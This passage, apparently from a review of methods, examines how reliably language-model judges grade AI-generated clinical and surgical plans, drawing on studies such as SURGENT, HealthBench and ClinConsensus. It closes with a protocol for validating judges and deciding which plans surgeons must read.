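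Matching two lists is an even narrower task. In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) had models list the side effects that 21 patients might expect from radiotherapy. A separate language model matched each list to one from oncologists, allowing for different wording. In a manual check of 30 examples, its decisions agreed with human judgement 96% of the time. No whole number out of 30 gives 96%, so the figure probably counts individual side effects, several per example. This result supports using a model to recognise that "hold Eliquis" and "stop apixaban" mean the same thing, but it doesn't show whether stopping the drug is right.

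### SURGENT's plan scores

Some researchers have a model judge the plan as a whole. In *SURGENT*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name in which several language-model agents, each representing a hospital department, contribute to a surgical plan. They tested it on tasks from 530 patient records and reported a "plan feasibility score" of 9.33, against 8.86 for the best competing system and 6.84 for the DeepSeek model on its own.

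GPT-4o assigned those scores by comparing each plan with a reference. It rated, from 0 to 1, how well the plan fitted the patient, how logical its steps were and how safe it was. By default, the overall score is the average of the three, so a plan rated 1 for fit and logic but 0 for safety ("unacceptable risks present") still gets 0.67.

The appendix defines the score on a scale from 0 to 1, so 9.33 is presumably 0.933 multiplied by ten. SURGENT would get that average if four plans in five were perfect and the fifth scored zero for safety but was otherwise perfect, or if its plans had only small faults. The paper reports no separate safety average, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

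SURGENT may also have an advantage when a language model such as GPT-4o grades the plans, because it chooses steps using criteria close to GPT-4o's. While building a plan, it uses a language model to score possible steps for safety, logical order and practicality, and keeps the best.

Five human experts rated other aspects of the system. They gave the department agents 4.65 out of 5 for realistic reasoning and 4.70 for working together, and gave the laboratory agent slightly lower marks. They also rated the system's case analyses for 20 patients, giving 4.68 for comprehensiveness and 4.69 for accuracy. These ratings are encouraging about the system's reasoning, but Shi and colleagues don't compare GPT-4o's feasibility scores with experts' marks for the same plans, so the 9.33 reflects only one model's judgment.

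### When a judge agrees with the experts

Atri, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' grades with GPT-4o's for answers to questions about weight-loss surgery in *A temporally Anchored Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery*. Five surgeons and two dietitians from five countries graded answers to 105 questions without knowing which system had written them. Agreement among these graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72. GPT-4o graded the systems on the same five-point scale, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the panel's.

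That correlation was measured across systems of widely varying quality, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o is reliable on individual answers. GPT-4o even ranked some systems in the wrong order. The experts gave a search-assisted system called RAG² 3.38 and the unaided model Meditron 2.68, but GPT-4o put Meditron slightly ahead, at 2.95 to 2.91. Atri and colleagues say that the correlation reflects relative rankings and does not independently validate clinical correctness.

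The scale's lowest mark covers answers that are "factually incorrect or potentially harmful", so a harmless error and a dangerous instruction can get the same score.

Changing a judge's instructions can affect its results as much as changing the model. Augnito Research (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured hallucinations (unsupported statements) in notes a language model wrote from 100 doctor-patient conversations. The first version of the judge flagged anything the conversation didn't state explicitly, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The second version accepted synonyms and reasonable clinical inferences, and could look up medical terms and drug names. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

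In the paper's example, the patient took Zestril, and the strict judge flagged "lisinopril", the drug's generic name. It also flagged a plan to avoid penicillin-based treatment, although the patient had reported a penicillin allergy. Such a judge would penalise a surgical plan for taking an allergy into account.

The second judge and the annotators gave similar averages, but they may not have flagged the same statements, and the paper doesn't report agreement statement by statement. The second judge may also be too lenient. It accepted "consider GI referral if symptoms persist", although the doctor never mentioned referral to a digestive specialist. That advice is sensible in a new treatment plan, but it is an addition to a record of what the doctor decided. The criteria have to suit the kind of document, and an evaluator should set them before seeing how they change the score.

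### Criteria written by physicians

Physicians can write the grading criteria and have a language model apply them. The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. A typical criterion is something a good answer should include or avoid, and a model marks it as met or not met.

*Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, matched or exceeded the average physician's agreement with other physicians in five of seven themes. But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the judgements that two or more of them made. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them about 77% of the time. Percentage agreement is therefore a poor measure here, and a kappa or a separate figure for unmet criteria is more informative.

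More recent studies suggest that models apply such criteria about as consistently as physicians do, at least on some tasks. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader had a kappa of 0.861 with the majority vote of three physicians across 1,296 judgements. Individual physicians averaged 0.810 against their colleagues. All the graded answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95% agreement between GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators on 3,864 items, which also came from one model's answers.

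Results from grading one model's answers may not apply to another's. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared how two groups of physicians graded 11 models' answers using the same criteria. Agreement was low in 5 to 7% of cases for the three models on which the groups agreed best, and in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Criteria written for individual patients are better suited to grading surgical plans. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) found that three experts and a judge gave exactly the same rating 80.1% of the time on average. The check covered 108 responses but only 12 deliberately selected patients.

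Judges can also be too strict or too lenient. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, every candidate grader model was stricter than the physicians' agreed marks. A strict judge wastes some of a surgeon's time on safe plans, but a lenient one is worse because it may pass unsafe plans. When *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested judges on mental-health chatbot replies, GPT models missed 90.7% of the hallucinations. OpenAI's o3 caught every omission, but more than four in five of its warnings were false. Stronger models have since replaced o3, but a judge can still be good at finding one kind of error and poor at finding another. *AI Consilium* (2026) therefore recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion, because agreement on completeness may not extend to safety.

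### Validating a judge before use

Buckley and colleagues compared eight language-model judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. On the management cases, which are closest to treatment planning, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 84% of responses within 10% of the physicians' scores. Physicians came that close to each other on 95% of responses. The gap was smaller when measured by kappa, which was 0.88 between the judge and physicians and 0.90 among physicians. The test included 258 responses but only three management cases, and newer models may do better.

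The choice of judge could change a study's result. With the same marking scheme on a set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians on 68% of responses, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude on 28%. The models ranked differently on other tasks, so a judge that works well in one study needs testing again in the next.

The team's protocol starts with at least two physicians scoring each of 50 to 100 responses, including both good and poor ones, from a handful of cases. The evaluator then compares the judge's agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other, using cases that were not used to adjust the judge. The evaluator also checks whether the judge favours long answers, answers written by AI or answers from its own model family. Buckley and colleagues found no consistent self-preference, but *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response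 Clinical Questions* (2026) reported evaluator bias, so it is worth testing for. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, adds that a judge related to the model it grades may overlook the same errors as that model, and that judges often confuse surface features with quality.

If a judge's agreement with the physicians is too low, the protocol recommends training it on their marks instead of rewording its instructions. Such training raised a smaller open model's agreement on all five tasks. On the management cases, however, the trained model reached only 80%, below Claude without this training, so an evaluator of treatment plans should test both models.

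For surgical plans, the most important result is how many unsafe plans the judge marks as safe. A set of 100 plans may include only ten unsafe ones, and a judge that catches all ten could still miss about a quarter of unsafe plans in the long run. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, evaluators need about 60 unsafe plans, and the judge must catch all of them. Most evaluators will have fewer, so they may have to insert errors into safe plans, although inserted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones.

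### Dividing the work

A validated judge can take over narrow, repetitive checks. It can pick out plans that are cut off or concern the wrong operation, match drug names and answer yes-or-no questions by citing a line in the record. It can also sort the plans so that surgeons read the most doubtful ones first. Surgeons should read:

- every plan that fails a critical item, and every plan on which two judges disagree
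- every plan for a patient with an absolute contraindication, or whose operation is an emergency
- every plan whose safety depends on the order of steps, since most of the judges in the gastric bypass study missed most order errors
- every plan with an instruction that the checklist doesn't cover
- a random sample of the plans that passed

Evaluators can't rely on a language model judge to flag the cases that need a surgeon, since the models in the German study rarely declined to give a mark. A surgeon must read any plan that a team might use for a real patient, however the model grades it.

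How much time this saves depends on the judge's accuracy. Suppose 20 of 400 plans are unsafe, and the judge flags 16 of those along with 38 safe ones. Surgeons read the 54 flagged plans. Four of the 346 plans that passed are unsafe, and a random sample of 60 has only a 53% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of about 180, so the surgeons would read about 234 of the 400 plans in total. If they find an unsafe plan in the sample, they should read all the others that passed.
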